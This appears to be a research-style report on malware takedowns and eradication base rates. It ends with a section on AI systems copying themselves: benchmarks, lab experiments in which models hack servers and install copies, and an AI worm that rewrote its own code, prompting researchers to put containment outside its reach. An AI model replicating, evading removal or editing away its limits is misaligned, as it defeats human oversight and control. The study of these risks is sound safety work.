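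The Retadup worm put disguised shortcuts on any drive connected to an infected machine, and opening one on another computer infected that computer too. The antivirus company Avast found a flaw in the worm's communications that let whoever controlled the command server delete the malware from every machine that connected to it. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast approached the cybercrime unit of the French gendarmerie, and a prosecutor approved the plan. In July 2019 the gendarmes installed a server that made the malware delete itself. It cleaned more than 850,000 machines, most of them in Latin America, without their owners having to do anything. Infected drives kept their shortcuts, and machines that never connected to the server stayed infected, but nobody could count either from the server.

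Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had abandoned the PlugX worm. PlugX is an old spying tool, and *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes a variant that copies itself onto USB sticks to reach computers with no internet connection. As with Retadup, somebody has to open a disguised shortcut on the stick to start the infection. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia, where Aimé and Meslay work, acquired the internet address that this variant contacted for commands. The address cost $7, according to *Researchers sinkhole PlugX malware server with 2.5 million unique IPs* (Vumetric, 2024).

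About 2.5 million IP addresses contacted Sekoia's sinkhole over six months, and 90,000 to 100,000 still contacted it each day. SecurityWeek's *Self-spreading PlugX USB drive malware plagues over 90k IP addresses* reports Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server or intercepted its traffic could command the infected machines. Neutralising the worm this way therefore depended on who controlled a single IP address.

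The same weakness let police delete PlugX. French police had control of the servers by July 2024, according to Courthouse News, and worked with the FBI to send PlugX a command built into its code that made it delete its files, stop running and remove itself. Help Net Security's *FBI removed PlugX malware from U.S. computers* (2025) reports that the FBI first tested the command to check that it did not damage legitimate functions or collect anything from the computers. A court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the operation, starting in August 2024. A 2016 change to US federal rules lets one judge authorise remote access to infected computers in many districts at once.

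The operation had cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). Cleaning machines in other countries required approval from those countries' authorities. The command could not clean infected USB sticks, which can reinfect cleaned computers.

Deleting malware from infected computers does not stop an active operator from starting over. In August 2023, the FBI used a court order to remove Qakbot, which spread mainly by spam, from victims' computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reported more than 700,000 infected computers. Small numbers of new Qakbot emails appeared that December.

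All these removals relied on malware that would obey whoever controlled its servers. Conficker's signature check ruled this out.

### Why the cases cannot be compared directly

The table puts the operations side by side. The sizes are rough, because some count machines over months and others count addresses or servers.

| Program | Main way of spreading | Takedown | Return | Size before, and after returning |
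|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | Hacked websites | April 2011 | None known | Over 2 million machines |
| GameOver Zeus | Spam | May–June 2014 | Under 6 weeks | 500,000 to 1 million machines; about 12,000 addresses |
| Retadup | Removable drives | July 2019 | None known | Over 850,000 machines |
| Emotet | Spam | January 2021 | 9.5 months | 1.6 million machines; 130,000 |
| Qakbot | Spam | August 2023 | Under 4 months | Over 700,000 machines; small |
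| Rhadamanthys | Tricking users into running it | November 2025 | None evident by June 2026 | Over 525,000 infections |
| StealC | Other malware and fake downloads | June 2026 | Under 5 months | Unknown; 102 servers |

The botnets that returned did so within a year, and those whose size was measured came back much smaller. The takedowns weren't assigned at random, so the table can't show how much of the difference the takedowns caused.

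Police choose botnets they can reach. Retadup had a flaw in its communications, and its servers were in a country whose police wanted to help. PlugX relied on one IP address that Sekoia could buy. Botnets without such weaknesses are less likely to be seized, so the seizures make removal look easier than it would be for a typical botnet. Police also prefer large botnets with capable operators, who are probably the most likely to rebuild, and this makes removal look harder. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

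Timing also makes the effect of takedowns hard to judge, because police tend to act when a botnet is large, and large botnets often shrink anyway. Emotet went quiet for part of summer 2019 and lost nearly all its active machines in March 2022, and neither drop came right after a police seizure. If a takedown had come just before either drop, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look like the cause.

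Whether a botnet came back also depends on what counts as a return. Customers of a seized service can move to another, so the harm can continue while the botnet stays down. A botnet's name can also stay in use after the botnet is gone. Police took down FluBot, an Android program, in 2022, but Spamhaus went on counting servers under that name because the same hosting arrangement served other malware and the old label was convenient. A reader of those counts could easily conclude that FluBot had survived.

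### The Mirai quarantine experiment

One study, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned its treatment to customers of a Dutch internet provider whose home cameras, routers or similar devices were infected with Mirai. More than 87 percent of infected devices were on the networks of broadband providers, so the people who could clean them were mostly ordinary households.

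The study covered 220 customers and combined a randomised trial with observations of how the provider normally handled infections. The provider quarantined some customers, restricting their internet connection to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. It only emailed others, and it did not notify a control group. Two other networks whose customers received no notice served as a further comparison.

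Quarantine cleared 92 percent of infections within 14 days. Email made no detectable difference compared with no message. But 58 to 74 percent of infections in the control group and the two comparison networks also disappeared without any notice, so quarantine accounted for only 18 to 34 percentage points. The takedown cases have no such control group, so some of the decline after a takedown might also have happened without it.

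Many infections probably ended on their own because Mirai, like the Morris worm, exists only in memory, so unplugging a device removes it. The infection went away even for some customers who tried to clean a camera by running antivirus software on a PC.

The low rate of reinfection is harder to explain. In the laboratory, vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within minutes of being cleaned, but only 5 percent of the customers who got rid of it had another infection in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory. Perhaps some customers had changed a password or replaced the device, but that would not account for all the infections that ended without any notice to the customer.

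The email result may help explain why national cleanup centres, which mostly notified customers, made so little visible difference to Conficker. Quarantine seems to work because it gets the customer's attention. However, the provider spends money and loses goodwill, while much of the benefit goes to the victims of attacks elsewhere. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* (Noroozian, 2021) describes quarantine as effective but costly.

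### What publishing Mirai's code changed

On 30 September 2016, somebody using the name Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on a hacker forum. The program had been infecting devices for about two months, and at its peak that autumn it controlled around 600,000. Three young Americans later pleaded guilty to creating it. Their arrest could not end Mirai, because anybody who had downloaded the code could run their own botnet.

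Mirai spreads automatically, but each Mirai botnet is relatively easy to remove because it depends on its operator more than Conficker did. An infected device scans the internet for others and tries a short list of passwords on them. When a password works, the infected device reports the new target to a server, and in the original design a separate program run by the operator installs the copy. Seizing the operator's servers therefore stops both the orders and the spread, and the remaining copies disappear as people restart their devices.

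Nobody could remove Mirai's published code. Within weeks of its release, other people were using their own Mirai botnets in attacks, including one on the domain-name company Dyn, whose failure in October 2016 made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many users. Later variants dropped the fixed list of passwords or added attacks on particular flaws in routers. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than four years of infection data and reports that the Mirai family was still among the dominant kinds of malware on IoT devices.

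Mirai was still active in 2026. In the first half of the year, Spamhaus found 254 command servers for Mirai and 594 for Aisuru, a botnet that reuses Mirai's code and has carried out some of the largest attacks on record. Together they made up 7 percent of the servers in the top 20 families. Both had fewer servers than in the previous half-year.

Mirai's history is almost the reverse of Conficker's. Its copies are easy to remove, but people keep releasing new ones, so the half-life of an infection is a poor guide to how long the family will last. The same would apply to an AI whose weights had been published, because people could keep starting new copies.

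### Command channels on public blockchains

Most takedowns depend on a company or registry that can suspend a server or domain name. Some operators have moved part of their command channel to a blockchain, a public record of transactions copied across thousands of computers. Nobody has the power to suspend it, and a message written into it normally stays there for good.

Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows machines, used Bitcoin's blockchain as a backup way to reach its servers. If an infected machine lost contact with its server, it looked up transactions from particular Bitcoin addresses and decoded the name of a new server from the data attached to them. Google disrupted the botnet in December 2021 by shutting down servers and accounts, and sued two Russians whom it accused of running it. Google later reported a 78 percent fall in infected machines. But the operators began a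 new campaign in June 2022 and recorded new server names on the blockchain.

The method has since spread to other malware. In October 2025 researchers found GlassWorm in add-ons for code editors. It stole developers' passwords, which could be used to infect more add-ons. It read its server addresses from notes attached to transactions on Solana, another blockchain. Its discoverers called it a worm, but the marketplace that hosted the add-ons disputed that it copied itself. In December 2025 the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than a million Android devices, switched to names registered on the Ethereum blockchain after opponents took down their ordinary domain names at least three times.

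A message on a blockchain usually contains only the address of a server, and defenders can read it as soon as the infected machines do. They can then ask the hosting company to shut the server down. But the operator can post another address for a small fee, and defenders have to start again, much as registries had to keep blocking Conficker's growing lists of domain names. Defenders can't post an address of their own because the malware accepts only messages posted with the right cryptographic key.

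An infected machine still has to read the blockchain, and much of this malware does so through a few public websites. Those websites can reject requests for the operators' records. A company can also block the websites on its own network, but few households would know to do the same for a television box.

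## From cases to numbers: base rates and eradication times

A pessimist about escaped software can get a low base rate of removal by counting persistent worms and using a strict test, and an optimist can get a high one by doing the opposite. Applying several tests to the same programs shows how much the rate depends on the test.

### Ten programs, graded

The table gives the state of ten programs in October 2026. Nine are familiar, and the tenth is Kelihos, a spam botnet whose operator kept rebuilding it. According to a Threatpost report reposted by Vulners, defenders disabled the original version in September 2011, when it was on more than 50,000 machines, and within three weeks a new version was running on 120,000. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* describes how defenders took over the final version in April 2017, when police in Spain arrested the operator, Peter Levashov.

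| Program | Did its authors lose control? | Neutralised, and how long after release | Running copies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes, within hours | Yes, about 2 days | None known since December 1988 |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Yes, over stray copies | Yes, 2 to 4½ years | Unknown |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Yes, within a day, except on isolated networks | Yes |
| Conficker, 2008 | Yes, over versions A and B | Yes, 3 to 6 months, except in some factories | Yes |
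| Sality, 2003 | Yes, in August 2026 | Provisionally, 23 years | Yes, on some 15,000 machines |
| Emotet, 2014 | For under ten months in 2021 | Probably, 9 years | Unknown |
| PlugX, USB variant | Yes, they abandoned it | Yes, by September 2023 | Very likely |
| Retadup | Yes, in July 2019 | Yes, by July 2019 | Unknown |
| Mirai, 2016 | Yes, once its code was public | No, after 10 years | Yes |
| Kelihos, by 2011 | Yes, in April 2017 | Yes, over 5½ years | Unknown |

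Several of these grades are judgement calls. Stuxnet's copies stopped spreading on their expiry date in June 2012, two years after its discovery, but The Hacker News (2026) cites Symantec's finding that an earlier version was already attacking Iran's nuclear programme in November 2007. Emotet's operators went quiet in 2023, but nobody cut them off, so they might still be able to direct some copies. Sality's grade is the newest and least settled.

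### How the share changes with the definition

"Irrecoverable" can mean anything from "a copy exists somewhere" to "a criminal is still using it to attack people". The same ten programs give these shares:

| What counts as irrecoverable | Programs | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody still has a stored copy | 10 of 10 | 100% | 78–100% |
| Nobody has shown that the last running copy is gone | 9 of 10 | 90% | 62–99% |
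| There is direct evidence of running copies in 2026 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 15–70% |
| Somebody still directs copies that do serious harm | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1–38% |
| The original authors still direct copies that do serious harm | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–22% |

The top row is an inference. Researchers analysed all ten programs, so they presumably kept samples. Mirai is the only case in the fourth row, and it is not counted in the last row because strangers kept using its code even though its three authors pleaded guilty.

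Conficker shows how much the rows can differ for a single worm. Defenders had cut its authors off from versions A and B by 2009, yet Asghari and colleagues note that the antivirus company ESET still ranked it as the world's sixth-largest botnet in June 2014. It can therefore be cited accurately as either a success or a failure for defenders.

The intervals in the last column deal with the smallness of the sample. Let *p* be the unknown share of failures in the wider class of programs, *n* the number of cases and *k* the number of failures among them. The calculation starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution for *p*, a standard choice when one knows little in advance. Each failure adds 1 to the first number in the brackets and each success adds 1 to the second, which gives

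*p* ~ Beta(*k* + 0.5, *n* − *k* + 0.5)

For one failure in ten cases, this is Beta(1.5, 9.5), which has a mean of 1.5/11, or 14 percent. The 95 percent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the distribution, runs from 1 to 38 percent. The usual convention extends the interval to 0 when no case is a failure and to 100 percent when every case is. Ten failures in a hundred cases would give about 5 to 17 percent, so most of the width comes from having only ten cases.

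One program can change the result substantially. In early August 2026 Sality's operator was still directing it, so the fourth row would have been 2 of 10, with an interval of 4 to 50 percent. Replacing Kelihos with SystemBC, malware that turns infected servers into relays for criminal traffic, would also make it 2 of 10 today. Briefly's *SystemBC Infects 10,000 Devices After Defying Law Enforcement Takedown* reports that SystemBC's developer kept posting updates after the police operation and that more than 10,000 addresses still show its traffic.

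The interval accounts only for the chance variation in random sampling, but the ten cases are not a random sample of the class of interest.

### How long it took

Eight of the ten programs have at least an approximate release date, so we can ask how many of those eight had not been neutralised after a given time.

| Time since release | Not yet neutralised |
|---|---|
| One week | 6 of 8 |
| One year | 5 of 8 |
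| Ten years | 2 of 8 |
| In October 2026 | 1 of 8 |

Defenders neutralised the Morris worm, WannaCry and Conficker within months, after their authors had lost control of them or given up early. People were making money from Sality, Emotet, Kelihos and Mirai or using them for attacks, and each took more than five years to neutralise or is still active. Stuxnet falls in between because its authors set its end date themselves. Eight cases can't establish a rule, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the data. But this pattern has an obvious mechanism, since an operator who loses a server can set up another, whereas an abandoned worm can do only what is already in its code.

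Time to eradication is much harder to estimate, because the Morris worm, which took about a month to eradicate, is the only program in the table with good evidence for it. For Conficker there is only the projection from the sinkhole data, 33 years from the peak, which assumes that infections kept falling at the median rate of 37 percent a year. They may not have. Dark Reading's *Conficker* gives Trend Micro's detections as about 290,000 in 2015, 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 in 2017 by the time it was written. At the projected rate, the 2017 figure should have been some 60 percent below the 2015 one. Detections are a poor measure of infections, but the lack of decline is consistent with the remaining infected machines having careless owners.

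If Sality's 15,000 infections declined at Conficker's median rate, the last would disappear in about 20 years, around 2047. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Sality can still infect files on its own.

### The viruses nobody remembers

A much larger sample gives a very different picture. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found a characteristic lifetime of 14 months for boot and macro viruses, once the sharp losses of the first two months were over. If that rate held for ten years, the share still in circulation would be

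e^(−120/14) = e^(−8.57) ≈ 0.0002

or about 0.02 percent, one virus in 5,000. For file viruses, with a lifetime of about 7 months, it would be 4 in 100 million.

These figures count a virus as gone when people stop reporting it, so they can be compared with a similar count from the table. Seven of the ten programs are known to be at least ten years old, and people still report three of those seven (43 percent), Conficker, Sality and Mirai. That share is more than 2,000 times the one in these figures, on nearly the same test.

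Most of that gap is probably selection. Programs get written about when they cause alarm for a long time or infect many machines, not when they reach one office and stop. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 worms last ten years. Books on security mention half of those 20 but only one in a thousand of the other 9,980, so they cover ten long-lived worms and about ten short-lived ones. A reader who counted them would conclude that half of all worms last a decade, when the true share is 0.2 percent.

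Choosing programs by how many machines they infected has the same effect, even if you ignore how long they lasted, because larger outbreaks take longer to clean up. At Conficker's median rate of decline, 1,000 infected machines take about 15 years to fall to one, and 6 million take about 33.

Still, 0.02 percent is probably too low. The published survival curve covers roughly the first 30 months of a virus's life, so the ten-year figure extrapolates to four times that length. The physicists also left out every virus that outlasted their 50 months of data. If one virus in 200 practically never died out, the share left after ten years would be 0.5 percent, more than 25 times as high, and the physicists could not have detected such viruses from their data.

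### Releases that nobody noticed

Counts of self-spreading programs leave out any that nobody has detected. In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a self-spreading program that had gone unrecognised for more than 20 years. Its parts date from June to August 2005, years before anybody found Stuxnet. It altered the results of high-precision engineering software, probably including a program for simulating crashes and explosions.

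SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) explains that the malware spread by itself, looking for other Windows 2000 and XP machines on the network, copying itself to those whose file shares had weak or default passwords, and starting itself there. Before installing itself on a machine, it checked for about 18 security products and stopped if it found one, unless an operator had overridden the check. It searched for new machines in waves until it had failed too often or met a stop condition. It spread so that every computer in a facility would give the same wrong answer, and nobody could catch the error by repeating a calculation on another machine there.

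Someone uploaded a copy in October 2016 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Almost ten years later, only one program flagged it, without much confidence. The name also appeared in a list of drivers, apparently from the US National Security Agency, that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. The entry beside it read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

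Undiscovered programs could raise or lower the base rate. If most are like fast16, whose careful builders limited its spread, they add cases that never became a public problem, and the true failure rate is lower than the famous cases imply. If some are still running undetected, they are uncounted failures. SentinelOne describes files, not live infections, so we can't tell whether copies of fast16 remain. Its sabotage component doesn't run on Windows 7 or later, so its harm has probably ended on all but very old machines.

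Noisy worms are easier to find than quiet ones. According to SentinelOne, enthusiasts wrote most worms of the early 2000s, which spread fast and carried little or no harmful payload. A record made up of such worms may be a poor guide to programs whose makers want to stay hidden.

### Cases that have not finished

Until 31 August 2026, Sality would have been a good example of an indestructible botnet, because it had run since 2003 without a central server that anybody could seize. But its infected machines accepted any computer that followed their protocol as a peer, and CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how defenders exploited this. Each infected machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes that they still answered. CrowdStrike got the machines to replace the genuine entries with sinkholes. The operator had no good way to repair the protocol, because Sality lives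 inside program files and a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

The disruption of Sality after 23 years does not show that long-lived botnets survive only because nobody has tried hard enough to remove them, since Sality may come back. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that nobody was arrested, the operator is unidentified, and it isn't clear whether he will try to rebuild. Kelihos came back after three weeks and Emotet after nine and a half months, so Sality's five weeks of silence is not much evidence that it is gone. Malware that Sality had already installed also keeps running. For eight years this was mainly a program that replaces a cryptocurrency address copied by the victim with one belonging to the operator, so some of the theft could continue with nobody in charge. The U.S. Department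 of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find and notify the owners of infected computers.

The opposite mistake is to treat a setback as permanent. In 2015 Asghari and colleagues called the fight over GameOver Zeus "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. That was reasonable at the time, because the operators had won the previous round, but they did not regain control of the botnet.

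An unfinished case should count as evidence that the program lasted at least as long as it has been observed. Leaving Mirai out because its end date is unknown would turn 1 of 10 into 0 of 9, and counting it as permanent would assume something nobody knows. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, so they count each patient towards the survival rate only for the months in which that patient was observed. Mirai likewise counts in the table of times only for its ten observed years.

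### Counting strains and counting machines

Sality survived for 23 years as a strain, meaning one recognisable program and its close variants, but most of its infections did not last that long. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) cites an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, of up to one million infected machines at its peak, compared with about 15,000 at the end. Defenders failed to eradicate the strain for two decades, but the number of infected machines had fallen by more than 98 percent before anybody took the botnet over.

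Totals also need care, because they can be much larger than a botnet's size at any one time. SocksEscort, a network of hijacked home routers that ran for 16 years, took in about 360,000 devices in total, but Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that it had only about 8,000 in February 2026.

The number of strains descended from Mirai depends on where one draws the line between them. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that criminals used Aisuru to start a variant, Kimwolf, in October 2025. When the security company Synthient published the flaw behind Kimwolf's fast spread on 2 January 2026, Kimwolf's growth slowed somewhat, but several other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices. US authorities then disrupted four such botnets in March. Defenders have had a string of quick successes if each botnet counts as a separate strain, but they have failed for ten years to eradicate Mirai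 if all of them count as one family.

The right unit to count depends on the purpose. The family matters to someone whose website is under attack, because they care whether any large botnet exists, whatever its name. Someone estimating the work a cleanup would take needs the number of machines.

### The place of these figures in a risk model

The formula for an AI that nobody can remove had two factors, escape and failed removal. The second of them combines two separate events, because a program can escape and then fizzle out before anybody tries to remove it. Splitting it gives

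P(uncontained) = P(E) × P(S | E) × P(F | E and S)

Here E is the event that the program escapes, S that it goes on spreading without help, and F that defenders fail to neutralise it within some time T. The vertical bar means "given". T has to be stated because defenders had failed to neutralise five of eight programs after one year, but only two after ten. For a danger that does its damage in a week, T should be one week.

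The record contains nothing on P(E), since nobody keeps a list of worms that stayed in the laboratory.

The nearest evidence for P(S | E) is the IBM team's finding that 5 percent of known viruses ever turned up on the machines it monitored. This is a rough stand-in, too low because some of those viruses were never released and too high because a virus that turned up once did not necessarily spread steadily.

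The ten programs are evidence only about P(F | E and S), because all of them had spread well beyond their starting point. Using 9 in 10 as the probability of everything that happens after an escape leaves out the spreading step, at which most viruses failed. Multiplying the rough figures of 5 percent for spreading and 5/8 for remaining unneutralised after a year gives a 3 percent chance that an ordinary self-spreading program does both once released. With the ten-year figure, 2/8, the chance is a little over 1 percent.

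The multiplication is exact only if all the factors describe the same kind of program. Here one factor comes from diskette viruses on corporate PCs in the 1990s and another from ten well-known cases spread over four decades. An author who builds a program to survive will probably raise both figures, which would make the product far too low for that program.

### Which class does a new program belong to?

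Every figure so far depends on a choice of reference class, and philosophers have long known that probability theory doesn't determine which class to use. A worm released next month could be classed as a self-spreading program, as criminal software, as a program for a particular operating system, or by whether it has an operator, and each class has a different frequency. Among the ten programs, all 4 with a working operator remained unneutralised after a year, compared with none of the 3 whose authors lost control or gave up early.

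Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, took this up in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). Philosophers had usually raised the problem against frequentists, who define probability as a frequency in a class and so must say which class. Hájek argued that the main rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a rational degree of belief, also face it unless they place so few constraints on belief that they give no guidance. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, a worm has one probability of failure given that it has an operator and another given that it has none, but no probability of failure apart from such conditions. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but we still have to decide which to act on.

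An older answer, from Hans Reichenbach, was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but it often fails to pick out a single class. For example, "worms with an operator" and "worms in factories" overlap, and neither contains the other. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer cases. After dividing ten cases twice, only four remain, and a result of four out of four is not a reliable statistic.

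Forecasters have a related dispute over what Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) called the outside view. The inside view predicts how a project will go from its own details, while the outside view ignores most of them and uses the results of similar projects. Kahneman's example was a team he had joined to write a school curriculum, which its members expected to finish in about two years. When asked about comparable teams, one member recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

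Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for decades on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the wider use of this method in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted that it works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as when a student writes another essay. But he argued that when something is unlike anything before it, each side can choose a class of past cases that favours its own conclusion and then refuse to discuss the details. This is partly true of the worm debate, where Yampolskiy compares a runaway AI to computer viruses and the Bitcoin network, while Hyppönen bases his view of malware on how quickly defenders now deal with self-replicating code.

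Defenders of the outside view reply that people nearly always think their own case is special, as the curriculum team did, and that anyone who claims a case is new should have to justify adjusting the estimate for it. That is a good reason to begin with a base rate, but it doesn't help us choose one. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people drop the phrase and instead name and defend the method they are using. He argued that the phrase had come to cover everything from counting past cases to loose analogies and gut feeling, and that the evidence for the outside view supported only some of these.

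A base rate for worms should come with its class, end state and deadline, and the class should preferably be one whose members share a mechanism that affects the outcome. The clearest such mechanism in the ten cases is having an operator. An escaped AI could be classed with the abandoned worms, or with the programs that somebody was working to keep alive, since it could direct its own copies. That choice would change the estimate more than any refinement of the interval.

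## AI systems that copy themselves: laboratory tests and real incidents

An escaped AI would be comparable to an operator-run botnet only if it could keep its own copies running. It would have to gain control of another computer, copy its weights there and start the software that runs them. It would also need its harness, the program that lets a model run commands instead of only producing text.

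A model may be able to copy itself when told to and still never do it unprompted. In the risk formula, the tendency to copy mostly affects P(E), the chance that a system escapes, while the ability to copy mostly affects P(S | E), the chance that an escaped system keeps spreading. Most experiments measure ability, by telling a model to copy itself and counting how often it succeeds.

### Testing the skills separately

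RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests separate skills an AI would need to copy itself. The tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine the copy runs on. Some involve buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a financial service's identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60 percent.

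The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to machines. Keeping access matters most to whether a runaway AI could be removed, because a copy that loses its machine is gone. The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

A model would have to complete every step in a row to copy itself, which is harder than its average score suggests. A hypothetical model that succeeds 60 percent of the time at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

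### Installing a copy on a weak server

Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, tested the whole sequence at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Each run used two simulated computers on an isolated network. A single prompt told the model on the first computer to break into the second, find login details there and install a working AI model with its harness. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

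The table gives the results for seven of the ten models tested. The Chinese company Alibaba makes Qwen, a family of open-weight models, which anybody can download. Anthropic makes Claude, and OpenAI makes GPT.

| Model running the attack | Model it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Runs in which it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
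| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

The highest success rate, 81 percent, was for Opus 4.6 installing another AI model on somebody else's computer, which is different from escaping. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model to install instead. The copy that Opus 4.6 left behind was also a weaker attacker than Opus 4.6, since Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19 percent of its own runs.

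The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the success rate falls to 73 percent for Opus 4.6, 27 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 15 percent for GPT-5.4. Refusals are a weaker barrier in open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to comply.

The newer Claude models did better mainly because they were better at installing the copy. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both gained full control of the target in every run, but in its 36 runs Opus 4 moved the weights across only 8 times and got a working copy twice. Breaking in was so easy that the models hardly differed on it, but they differed sharply on installation, as RepliBench would lead one to expect. Opus 4 and GPT-5 both came out in 2025, when the best models were already passing 60 percent on the separate RepliBench tasks.

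Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. It broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and that copy did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start, when the researchers stopped it. Nobody intervened during the run, but the researchers had set up each machine with suitable hardware and a planted weakness, and had arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name.

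One completed chain shows that such spreading is possible but doesn't show how often it would work. In a longer series of tests on simulated computers, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. These figures again exclude refusals.

Even a 6 percent success rate could be enough to keep an infection going, because a copy that fails can try again. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that tried one new target an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts and, at 6 percent, about 14 new copies. At half a percent it would make 1.2, just over the average of one new copy each that an infection needs to persist.

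The weakest point of that calculation is its assumption of an endless supply of machines like the ones in the test. The targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no monitoring, and they stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. Each also needed specialised AI chips (GPUs) with enough memory to run the model, and up to 119 gigabytes of free disk space. Few servers on the internet meet those conditions. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and their experiment did not test it.

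In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. A worm built on a published model would not need to carry the model with it, and removing every infected machine would not remove the published copy.

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

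The experimental worm from the University of Toronto had to find its targets as well as break into them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without intervention. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single GPU.

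On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The copies were on average 5.1 generations deep by the end, and 7 in the deepest runs. Only 44 percent of single attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures happened because the model wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this because other copies could return to a machine after a failed first attempt and try something different.

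Several features of the test network made this easier than a real attack:

- The researchers had planted at least one exploitable flaw on every machine. On a real network, the worm would also meet well-maintained machines and would have to find the weak ones among them.
- No machine ran software to detect or resist an intruder.
- The worm began inside the network, with access to a language model on outside machines that it had supposedly taken over earlier.
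- In the main runs the worm never had to install a model. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model for all the copies on a shared pool of GPUs.

Because of the shared pool, a "copy" in the main runs was a fairly small program that sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. In separate tests on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent). The worm relied on tools that the researchers had written to package and launch each new copy, because the model often made errors when it tried to do this unaided. With those tools, it started a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.

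The worm was slow compared with earlier worms. It took a week to reach 20 machines, whereas the Morris worm spread across the United States in an evening. Infections rose at a roughly steady rate at first and then levelled off, although a new worm normally spreads faster and faster as each copy starts infecting other machines. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show that acceleration.

Unlike WannaCry or Conficker, the worm is not limited to a fixed list of flaws. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm received the published descriptions while it was running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent). Patching would still have closed each of those flaws, but there may be less time to do it. Conficker appeared about four weeks after the flaw it exploited was patched,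 and a worm like this one might need only days.

Several times, the worm rewrote part of its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers put all their containment measures outside the machines it could reach. These included a check meant to keep the program from starting outside the test network. Morris and the makers of Stuxnet had put their limits in their worms' own code, where a program that edits itself might remove them.

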